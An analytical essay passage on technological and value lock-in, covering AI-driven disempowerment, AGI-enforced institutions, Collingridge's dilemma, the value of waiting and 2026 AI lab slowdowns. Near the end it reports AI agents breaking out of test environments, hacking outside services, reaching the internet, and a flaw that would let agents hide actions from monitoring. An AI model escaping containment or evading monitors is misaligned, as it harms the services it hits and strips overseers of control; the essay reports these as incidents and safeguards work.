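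For example, suppose 100 workers each get a bonus of 0.01 for every person who works as they do. Someone who checks everything produces work of quality 10 with 5 units of effort. Someone who delegates needs only 2 units of effort, and the quality is 8 when few people delegate but drops to 3 when all do. Ignoring the tiny effect of one person on the bonus, the payoffs are:

| | Everyone else checks | Everyone else delegates |
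|---|---|---|
| A worker who checks | 10/5 + 1 = 3 | 10/5 + 0 = 2 |
| A worker who delegates | 8/2 + 0 = 4 | 3/2 + 1 = 2.5 |

Each worker does better by delegating than by checking, no matter what the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The order of events doesn't matter, as in Arthur's second example, so this is lock-in without path dependence. Without the bonus, workers would do better by checking once nearly everyone delegated, and some would go back to checking.

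Hila offers no data, and dividing quality by effort is a questionable way to measure a payoff. By that measure, a surgeon who halved both her effort and her success rate would be doing just as well. Hila also describes other possible outcomes: a stable minority may continue to check, or organizations may require people to disclose their use of AI and show their sources.

The loss of judgement is the most worrying part of the model. A typist who tries a new keyboard can measure her speed, but a manager who can no longer assess a legal argument may not notice that the AI's arguments have become worse, and so may not know when to switch.

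### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will take over, which would make AI more necessary later. This is part of their broader argument that institutions that no longer need human labour may stop serving people.

People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have at least as much influence because these institutions need them. About 60% of US national output goes to workers, whose spending gives companies a reason to make what people want. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights.

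If AI did the same work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human workers would lose out to those that didn't. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. AI companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist. All this could happen without any AI system seeking power. People might remain comfortable but have little say, or at worst be unable to afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues predict a form of lock-in, since they describe the result as effectively irreversible.

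The process resembles the decline of transit as suburbs grew, when each loss of riders led to service cuts that drove away more. In both cases, many separate decisions remove the reason to maintain something that other people still depend on. But transit companies lost money when riders left, so they wanted those riders back, while a company that replaces its workers with AI expects to gain. Most former riders had chosen to drive and still had their wages and votes, and their cities could later pay for new rail lines. People who had lost their economic and political influence would have no comparable way to recover it. Kulveit and colleagues are making a forecast, whereas the decline of transit has already happened, but if they are right, the comparison is too reassuring.

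Oil-producing countries provide a partial test, because a government with oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but mostly don't work. So people can keep their political rights after they stop being economically useful, at least in a society where most adults still work.

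In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for treating technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out reactions that might slow or stop it. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

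Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, but his examples don't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanization, and he accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 did win limits on the use of AI, largely because the studios still needed writers. Workers who want similar protection therefore have more bargaining power now than they would once AI could replace them.

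## Institutions and values enforced by advanced AI

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence gradually, without anyone having to intend it. A government might also deliberately use AI to keep its values in force long after the people who chose them have died. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that this would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

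Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could preserve a detailed statement of an institution's goals and pursue those goals competently while staying loyal to them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, they argue, it could last for at least millions of years. They say much less about how likely this is than about whether it is feasible. They assume AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a human, though not necessarily better, and a well-funded effort to make the institution stable.

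### Preserving the goals

The founders of an institution usually leave behind a text, and later generations argue about what it means. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology. With AGI, founders could instead spend months discussing unusual cases with an AI until it understood what they wanted, then save a copy for later generations to consult. If scientists learned to simulate human brains, the founders could also save simulations of their own.

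Computers can preserve such a copy almost perfectly by keeping duplicates and using the majority value wherever they differ. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks; with five, about once in 100,000; and with nine, about once in 80 million. Each added pair of copies makes an error many times rarer, so near-perfect accuracy requires only a modest number of copies.

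These figures assume that the errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a data center destroys every copy inside it. The institution would therefore also need copies in many places. It would then lose its goals only through a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack.

### Carrying the goals out

An AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its values. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and intuitions, and the same may be true of AGI. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the hard decisions to fresh copies of the original AI, made from a saved version that never changes.

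For example, suppose the founders banned weapons that could kill millions of people. Three hundred years later, engineers want to build a machine that could deflect asteroids but also steer one into a city. The institution could start up 100 copies of the original AI, explain the machine to each in a different way, and ask for a ruling. If 97 approve, the founders' goals fairly clearly permit the machine. If the rulings depend on which argument each copy heard first, the founders' goals don't settle the matter, and a cautious institution would forbid the machine.

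The AI systems doing everyday work would follow these rulings. The institution could reset them often to a state it had already tested, put them through simulated crises, and have systems less exposed to new ideas check their work. It might also be able to inspect their internal calculations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues point out that this treatment could be seriously wrong if AI systems can be harmed, but an unscrupulous ruler might do it anyway.

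All this requires AI that shares the founders' goals, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it. The AI need not be smarter than people, and it can slightly misunderstand what the founders wanted. It can also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. They still consider this step less certain than the other two. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every way an AI's values might drift.

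### What ended earlier regimes

Plenty of rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever. Finnveden and colleagues examine four things that stopped them.

The first is death, since a new leader may have different views. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An AGI would not age, and copies would protect it from accidents and assassins. To avoid succession, rulers would have to entrust their goals to an AI or be kept alive by medicine. Ending ageing may make little difference by itself. Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so something else usually removes dictators first.

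Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or refuse to stop them. A regime with AI soldiers and police would not depend on people who might change sides. Other citizens could still rebel, but they would face far more AI systems than there are people. This assumes that the AI stays loyal and that the regime controls most of the computing power.

Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, using that much computing power to watch one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone in the world would cost several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten more years at those rates, the annual cost per person would be between $300 and $15,000. They also think a regime might only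 need to watch for a few things, such as weapons of mass destruction and attempts to build a rival power.

Foreign powers have ended many regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. They can also cause change without invading. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave it a reason to rearm. A world government would have no foreign rivals, but AGI does not by itself create one. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it.

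New technology also changes values. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this source of change would end once people or AI had invented everything important. They add that before then, an institution with a large enough lead could survive any invention, or stop research altogether. This assumes that nobody could secretly develop something that overcame its lead.

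Natural disasters seem a much smaller problem. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that one will permanently destroy civilization this century, and AI systems with nuclear power would need neither crops nor sunlight. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve this by giving up progress entirely. They also think a trillion years of stability is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere.

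### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-term future was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction would count, but they are most concerned with *global value lock-in*, which narrows the range of values that any powerful actor is likely to hold. They apply the term to cases that last at least millions of years.

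In the essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but one of the main cases he has in mind is a ruler who could change society at any time and never does. It also suggests that nothing changes, whereas a society might go through endless booms and slumps without leaving a narrow range. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects of history. MacAskill found that the term confused readers of his drafts and might lead people to underestimate how much they could achieve without locking anything in.

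An event counts as persistent path-dependence if it could easily have gone another way, its effects last for a large part of civilization's future, and those effects predictably make that future better or worse. If either the United States or China became dominant after AGI, the winner's government might still change many times in the next thousand years, so no particular form of government would be locked in. But which country won could still affect how well things go in the end.

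His third condition is the hardest to meet. If people stopped ageing, for example, the effects would probably be enormous and lasting, but it isn't obvious whether rulers who didn't age would become wiser or more stubborn.

### How values could persist

MacAskill bases his first mechanism on Finnveden and colleagues' argument. A dominant power could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and make every military and police AI obey it. The power could then check later versions of the AGI against the original. He compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that a country could irrevocably commit to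 retaliating against an attack, even when doing so would harm its own people.

People could also make their values last by living indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with the copies. Even people who chose to die could pass on their values if they could decide what AI systems, and perhaps their own children, would want. A dictator would have little need to spy on citizens designed to approve of him. People might also alter themselves. A religious believer, for example, could make herself unable to change her mind, whatever the evidence. But the same technology would let people try out new values, so it could speed up change as well as stop it.

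Other mechanisms remove sources of disruption, such as new inventions and rivals. One of them could work without a single ruler if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever settled a system first could then keep it indefinitely, and a brief lead in launching spacecraft could determine who owns most of the universe's usable resources. MacAskill thinks this could become possible surprisingly soon after AGI, because AI would greatly speed up research.

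He estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose we score possible futures, and the scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, so the variance is 900. Events this century determine which of two equally likely groups of futures we get, one averaging 33 and the other 67. If the standard deviation within each group is about 24.5, the remaining variance is about 600, a third less.

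In this example, what happens in the century greatly affects how well things are likely to go, but most of the uncertainty remains. A good future can still follow from the worse result. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement, and he offers no calculation for it. It is a more modest claim than the phrase "value lock-in" might suggest.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to stay in power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

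The idea depends on how fast the risks fall. Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of losing power in its first 10 years. The table shows its chance of surviving in three cases. In the first, the risk stays at 5% for every ten years. In the second, the risk stays at 5% per period, but each period is twice as long as the one before. In the third, the periods double in the same way and the risk halves with each new period.

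| Periods completed | Total years | 5% every ten years | 5% every period | Risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 310 | 20% | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | 10,230 | almost 0 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | almost 0 | 36% | 90% |
| 40 | 11 trillion | almost 0 | 13% | 90% |

With a steady risk every ten years, the regime almost certainly falls within a thousand years. With a 5% risk in every doubling period, it has a 60% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years, but it still falls eventually because its chance of survival tends to zero. It has a good chance of lasting forever only in the last column, where its chance of survival levels off at about 90% because the total remaining risk keeps shrinking toward zero.

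According to MacAskill, a regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of ending at any moment falls faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time since it began. A constant 5% risk in every doubling period narrowly fails this condition, because it corresponds to a risk at each moment that falls in proportion to 1/*t*. Even a slightly faster fall isn't always enough. If the risk were 5% in the first doubling period, 5%/2 in the second, 5%/3 in the third and so on, the chance of survival would still tend to zero, though extremely slowly.

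Both doubling scenarios require the regime to become very safe. If the risk is 5% in every period, the risk in the tenth period is only about 0.1% per century. If the risk halves each period, it is about 1 in 500,000 per century by the tenth, about 50 times lower than Ord's estimate of the risk that a natural disaster permanently destroys civilization. These figures would have to cover everything that could end the regime, including rebellion, its own mistakes and causes that nobody had thought of. Early survival would be weak evidence of such safety, because a regime with a constant 5% risk also has an 86% chance of surviving the first three periods.

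A regime can be terrible without being permanent, of course. By human standards, 10,000 years is a very long time.

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that if society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will probably enter one eventually. How much time it spends there depends on how hard the state is to leave. If societies have a 1% chance per century of entering a stable state and a 1% chance per century of leaving it, they will spend half their time in one. If the chance of leaving is a hundred times smaller, that rises to 99%. The argument therefore needs evidence that societies would rarely leave such a state.

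### Whether one power could become dominant

The economist Robin Hanson made an early criticism of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He objects that immortality would not enable anyone to take over the world, since it is easy to imagine many immortal beings competing with one another. He thinks MacAskill relies on a scenario in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses everyone else, which he doubts will happen.

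In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) raises a similar objection to the argument that MacAskill took from Finnveden and colleagues. He notes that the argument assumes most of the great powers will agree to set up a joint institution, and he finds it utopian to expect this while climate change puts the world under growing stress.

MacAskill's later essay answers the claim that lock-in needs one extraordinary AI or world peace by describing other routes. A country with a small lead in AI might turn it into a large one if AI sped up its own development, and could then dominate other countries without their consent. Regional powers have often arisen through conquest. This route depends on AI progress becoming extremely fast and rivals failing to copy it, which MacAskill thinks is fairly likely and Hanson does not. Countries that stayed independent could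 still use AI to entrench their own regimes or enforce treaties.

Holden Karnofsky, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite on the likelihood of lock-in, argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In 2021 he named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in that argument and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thought technology could largely remove ageing, disorder and natural disasters as causes of change, but was much less sure that it could remove attack from outside.

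Karnofsky wrote that military competition might continue indefinitely, though it could still have predictable results if it always favoured the most productive and aggressive societies. He added that the century could be important even without lock-in, because it might be the last chance to influence the change from a world run by people to one run by something very different.

Schliesser also objects that MacAskill neglects political institutions and treats technology as the cause of uniform values. He points out that writing greatly increased the variety of ideas. MacAskill compared the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of intense philosophical debate in ancient China before one outlook prevailed. Schliesser notes that historians also call it the Warring States period, and thinks the absence of an empire helped the variety of ideas survive.

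An AI-enforced constitution doesn't require technology to make everyone think alike, so the example of writing doesn't refute the argument. But Schliesser is right that separate states matter. Finnveden and colleagues' list of past dangers supports him, because foreign competition is the only danger on it that loyal AI can't remove without a change in world politics. The number of independent powers left after AGI arrives may therefore affect the chance of permanent lock-in more than how well anyone can store a goal.

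### Whether values would stay fixed

Hanson also doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age, but it tends to stop working properly over time.

Software is a better comparison than a firm, because a firm constantly replaces its staff and can't restore its founders from a saved copy. A program saved in 1995 may be identical today and still fail to run, because hardware and operating systems have changed. A preserved goal could have the same problem. An order to protect elections, for instance, may be hard to apply if one voter can make a million copies of herself.

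Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could avoid situations where its goals don't work. It could choose a safe but inferior option, stop research that led to difficult questions, or even forbid philosophy. This would probably make its values more stable, but it would require large sacrifices, and the institution would have to enforce the ban on everyone else. A ruler who wanted to explore new ideas would have to accept some risk of changing his mind. Finnveden and colleagues concede that all institutions willing to think hard about ethics might eventually reach similar conclusions. In that case the founders' choice would matter much less, except in institutions that refused to do so.

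The alignment problem may also prove too hard to solve. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the likely result would be a world ruled by AI systems with goals nobody intended, not a return to ordinary human politics. But alignment might also succeed only partly, producing AI that is reliable enough to help a dictator keep control for 50 years but still drifts over 5,000. Governments have strong reasons to fix failures that show up within a few years, but they might not notice a slow drift.

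Values and governments have never stopped changing, which seems to count against lock-in. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that change can end. A better reply is that many of the causes of past change are known, and AGI might weaken several at once. However, Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that their list of these causes is complete, and a single missing cause could bring down an institution over a million years.

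Lock-in could also happen without a ruler who wants it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use mathematical models and simulations to study how a population's norms might develop when people use AI often. They warn of value lock-in when developers align AI with values that stay fixed while people's norms change. If such an AI had existed in 1950, it might have kept advising people to follow the sexual morality of the time. The risk depends on people listening to the AI and developers not updating it. Developers also face a tradeoff, because an AI that resists every change to its values can't learn from moral progress, while one that adapts easily may pick up its users' mistakes.

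### When lock-in might be good

Most people would be happy to see slavery banned forever. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some stability may be necessary to protect human rights, prevent a war that destroys civilization, or stop someone else from locking in worse values. They suggest that an institution could resist all change except what comes through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

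It is hard to know what belongs on the protected list. Many thoughtful people in earlier centuries would have included their religion or the authority of husbands over wives. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could preserve errors that nobody can yet see. In his 2022 book, he hoped people would reflect for a long time before making any irreversible choice, with some limits on competition in the meantime so that the most aggressive societies would not simply win.

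Hanson thinks this remedy could cause the problem it is meant to prevent, because a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect reflection would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than through competition. His objection is hard to dismiss, since a body that could stop any country from growing too strong would itself be stronger than all of them, and its later leaders might not share its founders' aims.

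But refusing to create such a body is also risky, because a single country might then become dominant. The danger seems smaller when an agreement protects a few narrow rules and leaves enforcement to several independent powers. A ban on one kind of weapon, for example, gives its enforcers less control than a general power to preserve good values.

### How this differs from car dependence

An AGI-enforced institution would have an agent working to preserve it, which no suburb has. Car dependence has had defenders, from the motoring clubs of the 1920s to the users of the Highway Trust Fund, but if they all gave up tomorrow, people in a suburb of cul-de-sacs would still need cars, because the houses and shops would be just as far apart. By contrast, there might be almost no physical obstacle to changing an AGI-enforced constitution, and its rulers could perhaps rewrite it in an afternoon. It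 would be locked in because they would be very unlikely to do so and could stop anyone else from trying.

Active defence would undermine the usual ways of escaping lock-in. In Arthur's model, someone who wants to rescue the losing technology can work out the subsidy needed and save up for it, because the leading technology doesn't react. An AGI could notice the effort and stop it while it was still small. The southern railways spent months planning their change of gauge in 1886, and Stockholm tested its congestion charge for seven months before the vote. A regime that watched for organized opposition would look for this kind of preparation. Waiting for parts to wear out wouldn't help either, since the regime could replace each one with an identical part.

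It would also be harder to judge whether the outcome was bad. Economists ask whether people could replace an inferior arrangement for less than they would gain. Here, everyone outside the regime might gain from a change and be willing to pay for it, but the regime could still refuse. If it had also designed its citizens to approve of it, perhaps nobody would ask for a change, whereas people stuck in traffic can complain and vote for something else.

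## Deciding before the consequences are known

If a regime enforced by AI could stop every attempt to change it, people would have to prevent it before it existed, when they would know least about it. Ordinary technologies present a milder form of this problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). At first a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

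### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

Some of the early ignorance is unavoidable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology is still changing and its effects become evident only as people use it widely and build other things around it. In 1905 a town council could have kept cars out with a single vote, but it could hardly have foreseen shops that nobody can reach on foot. By the time such shops were visible to a council in 1965, its voters needed cars to get to them.

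The history of cars only partly fits the dilemma. When Cincinnati voted against speed governors in 1923, people already knew about the harm and could still have limited it fairly easily.

Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge cared less about predicting harm than about choosing technologies that people could easily correct, because he thought mistakes were inevitable. He called the cost of correcting a mistake its *control cost*. Where nobody could estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail.

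Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of electricity. One large power station would cost 1,000 million, while twenty small ones would cost 60 million each, or 1,200 million in all. If demand reaches only 600 megawatts, the region can stop after twelve small stations, at a cost of 720 million. If both levels of demand are equally likely, the small stations cost 960 million on average, so they are the better choice even though each megawatt costs more.

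Planners of large systems can also get caught in what Collingridge called a *hedging circle*. To be safe, they assume demand will be high and build enough to meet it. Customers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast appears to have been right. Shoup found much the same loop in parking requirements.

Genus and Stirling see gaps in Collingridge's remedy. He wanted groups with different interests to share power over a technology, each with a veto, but he never said how to decide which groups count or how to give weak ones influence. Small steps may also be too slow for a problem like climate change. And vetoes that can block bad projects can also protect bad arrangements. If every group affected by Stockholm's congestion charge had held a veto, the city could not have run its trial.

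### What waiting is worth

Sometimes every option is hard to correct. Once a dam has flooded a valley, nobody can restore what was there. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that people who compare only average payoffs will make irreversible choices too readily, because they ignore what they could learn by waiting.

Suppose building something now yields a gain of 100 or a loss of 80, with equal chance. The average is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10, so building looks worthwhile. Waiting a year lowers the payoff by 5 but reveals which outcome would follow. The builder then goes ahead only in the good case, so the average rises to 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45.

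Waiting has this advantage only because the loss is hard to undo. If the builder could correct a mistake and lose just 8, building now would average 46. The builder also has to learn enough from waiting. If the builder follows the year's research and it is right only 60% of the time, waiting averages 9, slightly less than building at once.

A rival may also build during the year. Suppose the company that waited would then get no gain but still face the same possible loss, perhaps because an accident would harm everyone. Its average would be −0.5 × 80 − 5 = −45. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting is worth

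45(1 − *q*) − 45*q* = 45 − 90*q*

This is more than 10 only while *q* is below 35/90, or about 39%.

Society should be willing to wait at much higher values of *q*. If the rival builds, someone else gets the gain that the first company misses, so society still averages 10, minus the 5 lost by waiting. Waiting therefore gives society an average of 45(1 − *q*) + 5*q*, which is better than building at once if *q* is below 87.5%. This means a company can have good reason to hurry even when society would be better off if it waited. But if the rival would use the technology to oppress people, its gain should not count, and the threshold falls back to 39%.

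### How AI companies tried to slow down in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This kept Anthropic's options open but gave its rivals less reason to expect restraint. A promise to pause discourages a race only if rivals believe it, and they have less reason to believe a promise that a company can drop when keeping it would hurt the company.

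In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" as AI takes over AI research, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not call for a slowdown yet, and the statement did not itself slow development or commit anyone to doing so. In the example above, tools for slowing down together would reduce *q*, and cutting it from 50% to 20% would raise the value of waiting from zero to 27.

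That same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller ones continued. The company wrote that meeting higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

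In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it had AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and ways to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Of the year's measures, this pause comes closest to the waiting in the example, because it was short and produced specific information. OpenAI could still choose whether and how to continue training, but the pause could not undo what the agents had already done. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

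In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued in September that the whole industry should slow the advance of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up (Amodei, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training, so a company that waits until afterwards to pause has already spent most of the money. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay very substantial in such a close race. That description is fair, since the leading model typically keeps its lead for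 about seven weeks.

Anthropic is using the time mainly to align the model better and to protect its weights from theft. Theft would be irreversible because nobody can take back a stolen copy, but better security does little to show whether the next model will be dangerous. Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Its staff can examine the model during that time, before they use it to help design its successor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

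Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products. Even so, the critic believes some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing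 method.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A federal task force has a 120-day deadline to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which falls around the beginning of February (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The accord leaves Congress free to write a stricter law later. In the meantime, it does nothing to slow the companies and gives nobody outside them the power to stop a training run.

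### Tools for keeping choices open

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users, watches what happens and then widens access. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Staged release also doesn't protect against accidents before release, such as OpenAI's. Amodei therefore proposes that companies assess the risks when they begin to train a model and when they begin to use it internally.

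Outside auditors can find what a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An audit is more useful when the auditors can return and somebody can act on their findings. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do, and regulators to be able to block a dangerous model.

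An expiry date ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it, so a mistaken rule stays only if they decide to keep it. They may still renew it without careful review. When the US transport law was about to expire in 2026, for example, Congress temporarily extended most of it. An expiry date can also end a good safeguard if it falls when the safeguard's opponents are strong.

Interoperability lets a hospital quickly replace an AI model that proves unsafe. This doesn't help if every available model has the same fault, and a weakness in the shared protocol can spread to the systems that use it.

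### Objections to waiting

Delay can do serious harm. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that a failure to innovate is irresponsible too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the example, waiting is worthwhile if the harm from delay is below 40 and no rival builds, but this average doesn't show who is harmed, and patients who needed a treatment this year gain nothing from a safer version next year.

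Rivals may also refuse to wait. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American work so closely. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have nothing newer to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. These are rough estimates, and China could still steal an unreleased American model.

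American AI companies are one another's closest rivals, so a law that bound them all would remove much of the danger of waiting. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, an explainer in Chinese, reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether companies could legally agree among themselves to slow down, since such an agreement might count as a cartel. The southern railways used a cartel to coordinate their change of gauge in 1886, but AI companies may need a law to coordinate a slowdown.

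Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first. Congress could repeal a ban, but it might be impossible to recall a superintelligent system that had escaped control. This is a strong reason to prefer a ban if it would also work in other countries, but a much weaker one otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. If so, Anthropic's own conduct is partly responsible for *q*.

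Early rules may also protect the companies that helped write them. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking this protection. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he doesn't say where the line falls. A $20 million audit would hardly matter to a company spending billions, but it could ruin a startup just above the line. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, and that business loses influence when an issue becomes politically important. His argument is more reassuring about a law debated in public now than about the years after public attention moves on. Opponents of a slowdown have interests at stake too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the idea, and his company would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

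Lawmakers could also lock in a poor standard. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved. To track progress, they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. If Congress wrote such a measure into law, regulators might have to use it long after its faults were obvious, as American cities did with parking minimums taken from a handbook. Amodei would let an expert agency set the thresholds. An agency could correct them faster than Congress, but it could also weaken them faster if companies pressured it.
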